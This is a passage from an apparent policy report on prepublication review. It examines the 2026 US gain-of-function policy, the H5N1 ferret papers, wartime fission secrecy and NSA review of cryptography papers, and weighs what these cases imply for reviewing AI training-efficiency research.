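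The funding agency then checks the attestations for every proposal it is considering and looks for risky projects that investigators and institutions failed to identify. It sends potential dangerous gain-of-function research to a single independent third-party review body that serves the whole federal government. The policy calls for members with knowledge of microbiology, medicine, laboratory safety, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement and national security, among other subjects. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Expedited reviews, for emergencies and matters critical to national security, take at most 30 days.

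"Independent" here means independent of the researcher and the university. The funding agencies set the body up, and government officials may sit on it alongside outside experts. The body has no veto, and the agency remains responsible for the funding decision, according to a guide to the policy by the CITI Program, which provides research compliance training. Bills introduced in the Senate and the House in March 2025 would have created a board with the final say on federal funding for high-risk projects.

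The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. This would improve on the 2017 system, in which the health department kept its advisers' assessments confidential and the web page listing approved projects went offline.

After the award, the institutional committee checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan. An investigator whose work unexpectedly begins to look like potential dangerous gain-of-function research should stop, analyse the risk and inform the funder. If the work may fall into the prohibited category, the investigator must stop at once and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. The duty to stop and report partly makes up for the uncertainty of reviewing research at the proposal stage.

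### Audits and penalties

Most investigators will attest that their work falls outside the risky categories, and checking every attestation would overwhelm the review body. The body may instead audit a random selection of up to 25 per cent of these attestations each year. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit very few.

An institution or researcher who breaks the rules may lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Grounds include making a deliberately false attestation and failing to recognise and report dangerous research that arose by accident. Agencies may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff.

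Funding agreements must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. The phrase comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for triple damages when someone obtains federal money through false statements. The policy relies on universities' need for federal grants and creates no new crime or inspection agency.

With penalties like these and a loose definition, cautious investigators will probably report too much, since they would rather lose some months to an unnecessary report than risk their careers by omitting a required one. The extra reports would slow the review body down. RAND's proposal for clearer criteria would help with this even if it changed no funding decisions.

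### Computational work and private money

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even on software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply when a proposal includes a plan to create or modify such an agent in the laboratory and the work would meet one of the policy's definitions. For computational research outside the rules, the White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

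The exemption follows from the policy's definition of its subject as research "with a biological agent". A computer file cannot infect anyone until someone makes the organism it describes, and reviewers can intervene at that step. Efficiency research has no equivalent step, because a developer can use a new optimizer just by copying the code. A rule triggered by a physical step would therefore never apply, so even the strictest American policy on dual-use biology is not a workable model for reviewing software.

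Private research also mostly escapes oversight. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop dangerous gain-of-function research at all US organisations. For now, an institution that receives federal life-sciences funding must check all its projects for such work, including those funded by others, and report it to its main federal funder once a year. Organisations without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, although not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. In AI, where companies developed most of the methods in Barnett's list of 36, a rule tied to federal grants would miss a much larger share of research.

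The policy also restricts federal funding for research abroad. Agencies may not pay for life-sciences research in countries of concern, or for research elsewhere outside the United States by institutions or people of concern. For other foreign projects, an agency must first judge whether the work could threaten public health or security and whether local oversight is good enough. Before the policy came out, the Congressional Research Service warned that limits on funding could push gain-of-function research to countries with fewer restrictions, or to companies that federal rules don't cover.

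### Proposals are binding, manuscripts are optional

The compulsory stages of review are over by the time a biologist has a manuscript. The policy asks journals and other outlets to "consider" procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and notes that editors could examine such manuscripts more strictly than in ordinary peer review. If a journal asks authors to identify such work in the cover letter, they must describe their precautions and say whether the institutional committee has reviewed the research, but a journal that does not ask may not learn of it. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal office for health emergencies, adds that the policy is not meant to impede researchers' ability to publish basic or applied work.

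The government could still influence a paper in two ways. The more concrete is the risk mitigation plan, which can require researchers to inform a publisher before they submit a manuscript, or to manage the release of information in other ways. Once the plan is part of the funding terms, researchers who break it may lose the grant. But the plan covers only projects that a reviewer identified as risky beforehand, and it is weakest when a harmless proposal produces an alarming result.

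The other is a general instruction to institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety of research. It is broad enough to cover a journal article. The policy does not specify who should apply the instruction to a manuscript, by what standard or by what deadline, so a university that wanted to follow it would have to create its own procedure.

By the definition used here, American biology policy has only the beginnings of prepublication review. Its main tool is the decision whether to fund an experiment with public money. Rejecting an experiment is one way to prevent an information hazard, because no paper results, but it also means nobody learns anything from the work.

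The World Health Organization (WHO) took a looser approach in its Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences, published in 2022, which is voluntary advice that countries can adapt to their own laws and resources. It covers laboratory accidents, theft and dual-use research together. It gives responsibilities to funders, institutions, publishers and individual scientists, but no one faces a penalty for ignoring it. Germany also relies largely on advice, from committees at its universities and research institutes.

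### Implementation by December 2026

The 2026 policy started a series of deadlines, counted from 20 July.

| Due date | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | Federal agencies | Set up the single review body |
| 17 November 2026 | Federal agencies | Issue guidance to research institutions |
| 17 November 2026 | Intelligence director and three departments | List the countries, institutions and people of concern |
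| 16 January 2027 | Research institutions | Set up review committees, appoint the responsible official and begin training |
| 16 January 2027 | Federal agencies | Write the new terms into grants and contracts |

The table's date for agency guidance is uncertain because the policy's implementation section allows 120 days but its opening section allows 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice that announced the policy to grant holders on 28 July, uses the shorter period. The longer period would move the date to 16 January, which is also the deadline for universities to have their committees in place.

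Universities also have to work out whether they need a committee. The CITI Program found that one section of the policy requires a committee only at institutions that propose or support potentially dangerous federally funded research, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-sciences funding. Under the second section, a small college with a single federal grant for pollination research would need five qualified reviewers.

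By late November 2026 there was little public evidence of progress. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, included NIH notices as recent as 16 November but still placed the biology policy under future changes. It advised institutions to keep watching for agency guidance and mentioned none that had appeared. The government had not prominently announced the review body's members or procedures. Agencies may have done more than they have made public, but a university that wanted to submit a risky proposal at the start of December had no published NIH procedure to follow.

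The delay matters because, under the executive order, projects that NIH has identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. NIH confirmed on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page in September that the pause was still in force. Some of these projects have been waiting since mid-2025 for a review that nobody could conduct.

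While the pause lasts, it also reverses the incentive to report too much. An investigator who flags a project now can expect it to stop with no date for a decision, whereas one who attests that the same project is harmless can carry on, at the risk of a later audit by a body that may not yet exist. The system depends on honest reports from investigators, who now have more to lose by reporting honestly than at any other time.

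## What has review in biology achieved, and what carries over to efficiency papers?

The 2026 policy is too new to have results, but the earlier American rules have a record. It includes the clearest example of prepublication review in biology, in which a government panel tried to change the contents of two finished papers.

### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it did not spread from person to person. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had mutated the virus so that it spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached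 a similar result at about the same time. The US government had funded both projects, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling the mutated virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press eagerly took up the story.

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature* in October 2011, according to a press statement by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2012). The board advises the US government on legitimate research that could be misused. Accounts differ on whether the journals' editors or government officials asked for its opinion. The board had 25 voting seats for experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing, but no legal power over what a journal printed. According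 to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at this stage because of dual-use risk.

In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to print the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and selected researchers to receive the complete versions. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the risk of deliberate misuse. It was less concerned about an accident in a laboratory that repeated the work. In January flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such experiments, but it lasted about a year.

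In February a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva led to a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts, which included more information on how well the altered viruses spread. On 30 March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

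The board chose full publication partly because it had come to think the research less dangerous than it first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, gave a further reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: there was no good international system for passing details withheld from a paper to the people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that another member, Michael Osterholm, voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full because he thought the revised text would still directly enable others to repeat the experiment.

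In April the NIH director and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice, The Scientist reported, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export of sensitive technology. Export law gave Dutch officials a veto, which the American board never had. Fouchier disputed that he needed a licence but applied for one and received it, and *Science* published his paper in June.

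### Review that starts with a manuscript

By the time the board voted, it had little left to protect. An audience in Malta had already heard the main result, and two teams knew how to produce it. Cutting details from the paper would have hidden only part of what one team knew. Osterholm reported that Fouchier had already found another mutation, not included in the manuscript, that made the virus transmissible without repeated passage through ferrets.

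The two simultaneous discoveries also show that rediscovery can be quick. When two groups reach the same result within months, withholding one paper achieves little unless the reviewer also withholds the other. One pair of laboratories working on a well-known question cannot establish how common this is. But far more groups are trying to make AI training cheaper than were trying to make H5N1 airborne, so a reviewer of efficiency papers should expect simultaneous discovery at least as often.

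Public argument over the papers did some of the damage that redaction was supposed to prevent, since anyone who followed the news learned that a transmissible H5N1 was possible. Competitors would likewise learn from a public dispute over a training method that such a method was possible, as DeepSeek did from the release of OpenAI's o1. A reviewer could avoid this by deciding in private, but outsiders could not then judge whether the decisions were good.

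Redaction suits efficiency papers less well than it suited the flu papers. The board could at least describe health officials and vaccine researchers as a separate group from possible attackers. With an optimizer, the readers best able to check the full method are often the frontier developers whose progress the review is meant to slow. An optimizer paper also contains little to remove. The central calculation in Muon takes up less than a page of code, and without it nobody could test the paper's claim.

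Delay is the one effect the case shows clearly. Kawaoka's paper appeared about seven months after he submitted it, although ordinary peer review would have taken up some of that time. Seven months is a long time in AI. DeepSeek adopted Meta's method for predicting several tokens ahead in about eight months. If review delayed a similar method by seven months, and nobody else published it in the meantime, a developer might get it after about fifteen months instead of eight.

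American biology policy has since moved the decision to an earlier stage. Wain-Hobson reads the 2026 policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, so the federal government would no longer fund the kind of work that led to the disputed manuscripts. This works only if someone can recognise the danger in a proposal. A reviewer could have seen from Fouchier's and Kawaoka's plans that they wanted to find out whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. A proposal for a new optimizer would state just as clearly that it aimed to train models with less compute, but so would hundreds of others that led to no improvement.

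### A handful of reviews and forty suspensions

Between 2017 and 2025, the federal health department's panel for reviewing enhanced-pathogen research considered only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025), an article in the magazine *Reason*. The panel never saw the disputed bat coronavirus experiments that critics most wanted it to examine.

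According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the existing rules argued that these numbers were low because few projects involved potential pandemic pathogens, so the oversight was sufficient. Critics answered that agencies were not sending the panel the work it should have seen. A review may work mainly by discouraging people, so it would help to know how many proposals scientists withdrew after agencies referred them to the panel. The health department did not publish that number, saying that confidentiality allowed candid discussion of proposals.

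Journals' screening records raise the same difficulty. *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?* asks in its title why screening has turned up so little, and treats H5N1 as the exceptional case. Editors may flag few manuscripts because few are dangerous, because risky work goes to other journals, or because nobody recognises it. A count of flagged manuscripts would not distinguish these explanations. An AI conference that flagged three of the thousands of papers it screened would face the same question, and would need someone to check a sample of the papers it had passed.

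In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects under the president's order on dangerous gain-of-function research, and all 40 were still suspended a year later. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, says that about half of the projects concerned tuberculosis. Scientists do not usually consider tuberculosis a candidate for a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use a pathogen directly.

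Hardly any of the suspended projects were in virology, the field that had prompted the order. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a long-standing critic of such research, told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition. He accused the NIH's virology officers of deliberately failing to report them. Ebright is a party to the dispute and offered no proof that the omissions were deliberate, but the list does not seem to reflect pandemic risk, since the review appears to have stopped harmless work while missing dangerous work.

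### Complaints from both sides

Some of these errors come from the wording of the rules. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day meeting in October 2024 where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed that year's merged policy. The participants supported its aims but found its terms so open that two universities could apply the same rule quite differently. One group discussed colleagues who "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also complained that institutions would get no money for the extra work.

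The organisers invited participants through professional networks, and the government withdrew the policy before it took effect, so the workshop is evidence of how these specialists interpreted the policy, not of the policy's effects. Even so, interpreting such rules is the participants' job. A computer science department would have to hire or train someone to do that work before it could have the same debates.

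The 2026 policy has drawn similar complaints. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, told *Science* (quoted in SEJ) that the possible ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Lipsitch has long argued for stricter control of risky pathogen research, so a dislike of regulation doesn't explain his objection. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also pointed out that researchers often cannot predict an experiment's result. ASM (2026), the microbiologists' society, objected that the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

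The government replies that the policy does not ban the development of essential medical products and countermeasures, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, also wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that an independent board will examine the doubtful cases, so funding agencies will no longer be able to evaluate their own work.

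Bhattacharya's answer addresses Ebright's complaint better than it addresses Gronvall's. A board outside NIH might catch virology projects that programme officers had failed to report, though the agencies will still make the final funding decisions. The board does not help a scientist who cannot tell whether her experiment falls under the definition and drops it to be safe. Nobody will record that experiment, so the research lost to vague wording will be as hard to measure as the accidents the policy prevents.

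### Lists of agents and recognisable harm

Until the 2026 policy dropped the list of 15 agents, American biology reviewers could start by checking whether a proposal involved one of them. The list missed anything not on it, but two people checking the same proposal against it would usually agree. Efficiency research has no similarly limited set of topics. A list naming optimizers, attention, mixture-of-experts, quantization and data filtering would cover a large share of all language model research. It would still miss important work, which can first appear in papers on other subjects, as the Transformer did in a paper on machine translation.

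Authors could also avoid a list of methods by describing their work differently. The Congressional Research Service warns that a narrow definition of gain-of-function research lets people continue the work under another description. A researcher with a new optimizer could present it as a study of training stability, perhaps honestly, since many methods improve both stability and efficiency. A list could help reviewers decide which papers to read first, but not which ones are risky.

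A harmful outcome is easier to recognise in biology than in efficiency research. In the H5N1 experiments, a healthy ferret either caught the virus through the air or did not. It was less certain whether the result applied to people, and the board changed its mind partly because the revised papers described the viruses' spread more fully. Efficiency researchers use small language models much as flu researchers use ferrets, but a small model is a worse stand-in. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, a method looked wasteful in one small model and almost harmless in a model twice its size. A reviewer who trusted the smaller test would have had no reason to look at the method again.

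Efficiency research is easier to review in one respect, because an improvement can be measured as a compute-equivalent gain, whereas biologists have no agreed unit for how much more dangerous a virus has become. Authors could report the gain at several model sizes, and a reviewer could see whether it rose with size. But this measurement doesn't establish how large a gain would be harmful. Almost everyone agrees that a pandemic would be a disaster, so biologists argue mostly about probabilities and benefits. Reviewers of an efficiency paper could agree on every measurement and still disagree on whether faster progress in AI was bad.

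A reviewer in biology can sometimes suggest a safer experiment. The Congressional Research Service describes proposals to study dangerous mutations in weakened strains, or to alter an animal so that it develops the human disease. Defenders of gain-of-function research reply that only the real experiment can prove that a natural virus could acquire pandemic potential. Efficiency research offers fewer safer substitutes because its purpose is to save computing resources, and a weakened optimizer would save less. Researchers could choose problems that matter mainly to small users, such as fitting a trained model onto a phone, but a reviewer would have to suggest that before the project began.

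### Materials, money and the reviewers' own interests

Even after the H5N1 papers came out in full, few readers could have repeated the work. They would have needed the virus, a high-containment laboratory and trained staff. The United States registers those who handle the most dangerous agents, and in 2023 it had 8,599 people and 226 organisations registered, according to the Congressional Research Service. So even if a decision to publish is mistaken, other controls remain in place.

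Training a frontier model also requires scarce equipment, but whereas the people one fears most in biology usually lack the materials, the AI companies that advocates of review want to slow already own the chips. The people who lack chips are mostly students and small firms. Publication would therefore often be the last point at which anyone could keep an efficiency method from a frontier developer, and nobody could undo a wrong decision to release it. This is a reason to examine the rare important paper carefully. A review limited to dangerous equipment would burden the wrong people, unless it covered the developers' own computing centres.

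Reviewers in biology get most of their power from public funding. The conditions on that funding can cover a whole institution, as NIH's safety guidelines for work with modified DNA do. An AI funder could similarly ask a university to review all its efficiency research in return for a grant. This condition would still not apply to companies, which developed most of the methods on Barnett's list.

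A strict condition on grants could backfire. Gillum and colleagues' participants feared that rules limited to federal funding would push research into less regulated places. An AI researcher can often take a job at a frontier developer, which would use the method in its own models and might never publish it. The review would then have given that company an advantage that publication would have shared with everyone. The size of this risk depends on how many researchers would move to avoid a delay of some months, and a short embargo seems unlikely to drive away many who had chosen a university for other reasons.

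The reviewers' commercial interests also differ. Biology's reviewers are hardly neutral, as Ebright's complaint about NIH shows, and virologists have a professional interest in virology. But a member of the 2011 board could not have used an early look at Fouchier's manuscript to overtake a competitor in a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the people who can judge how an optimizer will behave in a very large training run work for companies that would profit from using it. They might recommend holding back a paper because it was dangerous, because their company had already found the method and wanted to keep it private, or because a few months' delay would let their company use it first.

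A panel could exclude experts with conflicts of interest, but it would lose much of its knowledge of large training runs. It could instead ask them narrow technical questions without showing them the whole manuscript, though an expert may guess the method from the questions. Biology's usual safeguard, a declaration of conflicts of interest, would identify these reviewers, but they would still remember what they had read.

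## What happened when physicists and cryptographers tried prepublication review?

In 1940, American physicists began sending papers on uranium to a committee of colleagues for review before publication. In the early 1980s, some cryptographers, who study how to make and break codes, began sending their own papers to an intelligence agency. The sensitive result was often a single measurement or a general mathematical procedure, which is closer to a training method than the work with dangerous organisms that biologists review.

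### Szilard's appeal and the French reply

As Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised in the early 1930s that if a particle striking a nucleus released two more, the process could repeat in an enormously powerful chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He also suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

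In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely and answered Szilard's call for secrecy with "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium experiments without mentioning secrecy. Joliot received no cable, and in March his team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

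The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and just sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi disliked secrecy but gave way to Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, and asked the journal to wait. Szilard's circle then proposed a wider scheme to the French. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile the authors would send copies to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the effort.

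Joliot refused. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, two refugees had proposed without senior backing. If others published first, his team might lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power. A news release had also wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already. Only Paris and Columbia were doing this kind of experiment, but each believed that many laboratories were. If Joliot had known this, the pact might have looked more workable to him.

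In April the French group published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and Weart credits the French paper with starting official nuclear research in both countries. The Columbia group gave up and let the *Physical Review* print its papers.

### What the fission committee stopped and what it missed

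Scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but those in the neutral United States largely kept publishing. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design and asked others to withhold theirs. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had no established reputation to rely on. The government's uranium committee took no action. An admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists organise their own censorship.

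The most important result they kept secret was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked too. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption themselves, got too high a figure and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it.

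Weart says that publishing the figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. He is right to be cautious, since the secrecy would have failed if the Germans had measured the figure correctly themselves. The secrecy also kept the figure from friendly scientists. French physicists who escaped to England had already settled on deuterium, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as a poor choice.

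Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin and a member of the National Research Council, set up the committee. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project, dates his proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. When a journal editor was unsure about a uranium paper, he sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the other five members of his subcommittee and then told the editor their decision. They approved some papers and withheld others. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

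Nobody had to take part. As German troops were overrunning France, Ernest Lawrence, who led nuclear research at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that physicists were now "essentially on a war basis".

One important paper appeared before the system was fully working. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton had sent Szilard a manuscript predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn, in several steps, into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication, but on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first of those steps, the creation of neptunium. They were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not seen the connection with fission, so they would not have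 known that a plea for restraint applied to them. Efficiency researchers who can test a method only on small models could be in the same position.

The neptunium letter drew protests from as far away as Britain, which helped Breit win support. According to Weart, Breit's committee imposed complete censorship on American fission research within weeks. The *Smyth Report* calls the arrangement very successful, but adds that papers soon stopped coming in because most physicists had gone into war work. From then on, secrecy depended mainly on their employers. A wartime item in TIME announced the "voluntary censorship" and noted that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice, so a foreign reader could at least tell that American physicists were publishing less.

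### Export law and invention secrecy orders

Cryptographers faced pressure from the government before they had any system of review. In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that papers at a forthcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports, which covered some cryptography. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the symposium went ahead, though some professors presented their students' papers to make sure their universities would defend them. The government took no action, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

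The University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date and did not say how he could appeal.

The order rested on a 1951 law that required the Patent Office to impose secrecy when the head of a defence agency judged that disclosing an invention would harm national security. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations found that between 4,100 and 5,100 such orders had been in force at any time over some twenty years, and that no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. Orders could also stay in force after they were no longer needed. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile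 in 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until 1975.

The NSA had requested the order against Davida, and the Patent Office withdrew it in June 1978 after public protests. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in the open literature. Inman had personally approved another order, on a voice scrambler that a group of Seattle inventors wanted to sell, after his reviewers disagreed about it. He said the NSA should err on the side of national security when in doubt. The Patent Office lifted the scrambler order in October.

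Inman also said a secrecy order would have been out of the question if Davida had published in an academic journal instead. The law therefore applied to inventors who sought patents but not to researchers who posted their results without seeking one, as most efficiency researchers do. Export rules could in principle cover publication too, but in 1978 the Justice Department advised that the existing rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. It thought prepublication review might be lawful with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed, but his agency's legal powers were doubtful enough that it had good reason to seek the researchers' cooperation.

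### Voluntary review by the NSA

The American Council on Education, a university association, set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. The group included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. It rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Instead, *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) set out a trial of voluntary review.

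Under this plan, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any proposed changes, cuts or delays, and would explain them "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could turn to a panel of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or follow the advice.

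Davida was the group's only dissenter. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real cryptographic systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were needed.

From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American basic research, sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. Fred Weingarten, an NSF programme officer, refused to accept reviews of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". In 1980 the NSA asked to fund part of a proposal by the computer scientist Leonard Adleman, and the NSF at first held back its own money for that part. Adleman said he would not take NSA funds. The NSF approved his grant in December, on condition that it could review potentially secret results for up to 60 days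 before publication. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists such grant conditions among several practices that caused conflict between academic and government cryptographers.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the voluntary plan. It had national security concerns about two and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. In 1989 the agency put its approval rate at about 93 per cent. Review seems to have been a light burden for authors who took part, but these figures don't cover those who chose not to.

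The agency itself was not satisfied. Wallerstein reports that it feared a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might slip through review and do serious damage. It also thought it was dangerous to run the security review at the same time as the journal's review. Voluntary review of efficiency papers could likewise handle dozens of ordinary papers smoothly and miss the rare dangerous one.

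### The paper that Xerox held back

In 1989 an attempt to keep a cryptography paper secret failed. The paper was, in effect, about efficiency. Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, had designed encryption methods that ran fast on ordinary computers, so people could have strong encryption without expensive equipment. He estimated that the federal encryption standard, which was designed for special hardware, ran 5 to 10 times slower in software than an equally secure method designed for software would.

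*Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that Xerox showed the paper to government officials while seeking an export licence for a program. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish, while an NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper. Xerox did not publish it, but said this was its own business decision and denied that NSA pressure had played any part. However, John Gilmore, a computer consultant, wrote in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989) that the NSA, a customer of Xerox, had threatened to take its business elsewhere.

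Gilmore had a copy from one of Merkle's reviewers, and on 13 July he posted it to a computer network that reached more than 8,000 sites. He said Xerox had been handing out copies without conditions for months before the NSA heard of the paper. Merkle disagreed with the posting, but neither he nor Xerox could reverse it. AI researchers also show drafts to colleagues, any of whom can now post a paper worldwide in minutes. A review that begins with a finished manuscript therefore depends on the discretion of everyone who has seen it.

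### How many people, and against whom?

In spring 1939, two laboratories could have kept the neutron results secret, but the attempt failed because one of them refused. Cryptography in 1982 had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. Wallerstein thought the field's small size and the NSA's expertise made it unusual and its solution hard to copy. Efficiency research is a far larger field, and many of its experiments need only one server, so a voluntary agreement could not include everyone able to run them.

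It might be easier to withhold large-scale measurements. The Germans knew that carbon was a possible moderator but lacked the correct figure. The closest equivalent in efficiency research is a measurement of how a method's gain changes as training runs grow, which few groups can afford to make. A reviewer could let researchers publish a method but ask them to withhold that measurement. Frontier developers can run the test themselves, so this would delay them only by the time the test takes, unless they made a mistake or overlooked the method. Smaller developers could not run the test, so it would set them back more.

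The physicists also had a common enemy. Lawrence accepted censorship because of the war, and the scientists who shared the secrets were on the same side. The NSA was concerned about many foreign governments, and cryptographers in peacetime were much less willing to treat their own papers as a threat. Frontier AI acceleration involves no such enemy. The developers a review would try to slow are lawful companies, some in the same cities as the universities whose papers it would cover.

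Some advocates of slowing AI therefore consider voluntary restraint inadequate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits research towards AI much smarter than humans and checks that members comply. It estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That figure is a rough guess, and it concerns a pause in development rather than publication, but Joliot's doubts about the 1939 pact apply to both. If only the United States reviewed efficiency papers, DeepSeek could still publish its methods and American developers could still read them.

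### Customers and unexplained objections

Fission had no customers in 1940, although Joliot's hopes for nuclear power had already influenced his decision. Encryption had customers by the late 1970s, and US exports of cryptographic devices rose from $800,000 in fiscal 1978 to $1.8 million in 1979. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981) based its policy analysis on a projection of growing private need for privacy and security. Wallerstein pointed out that too much secrecy could harm national security by leaving businesses open to foreign agents who tampered with their data. Efficiency methods are in still greater demand, because anyone who pays for computing can use them to save money at once. Breit could promise authors credit later, but publishing a method later does not compensate users for the higher computing bills they paid in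 the meantime.

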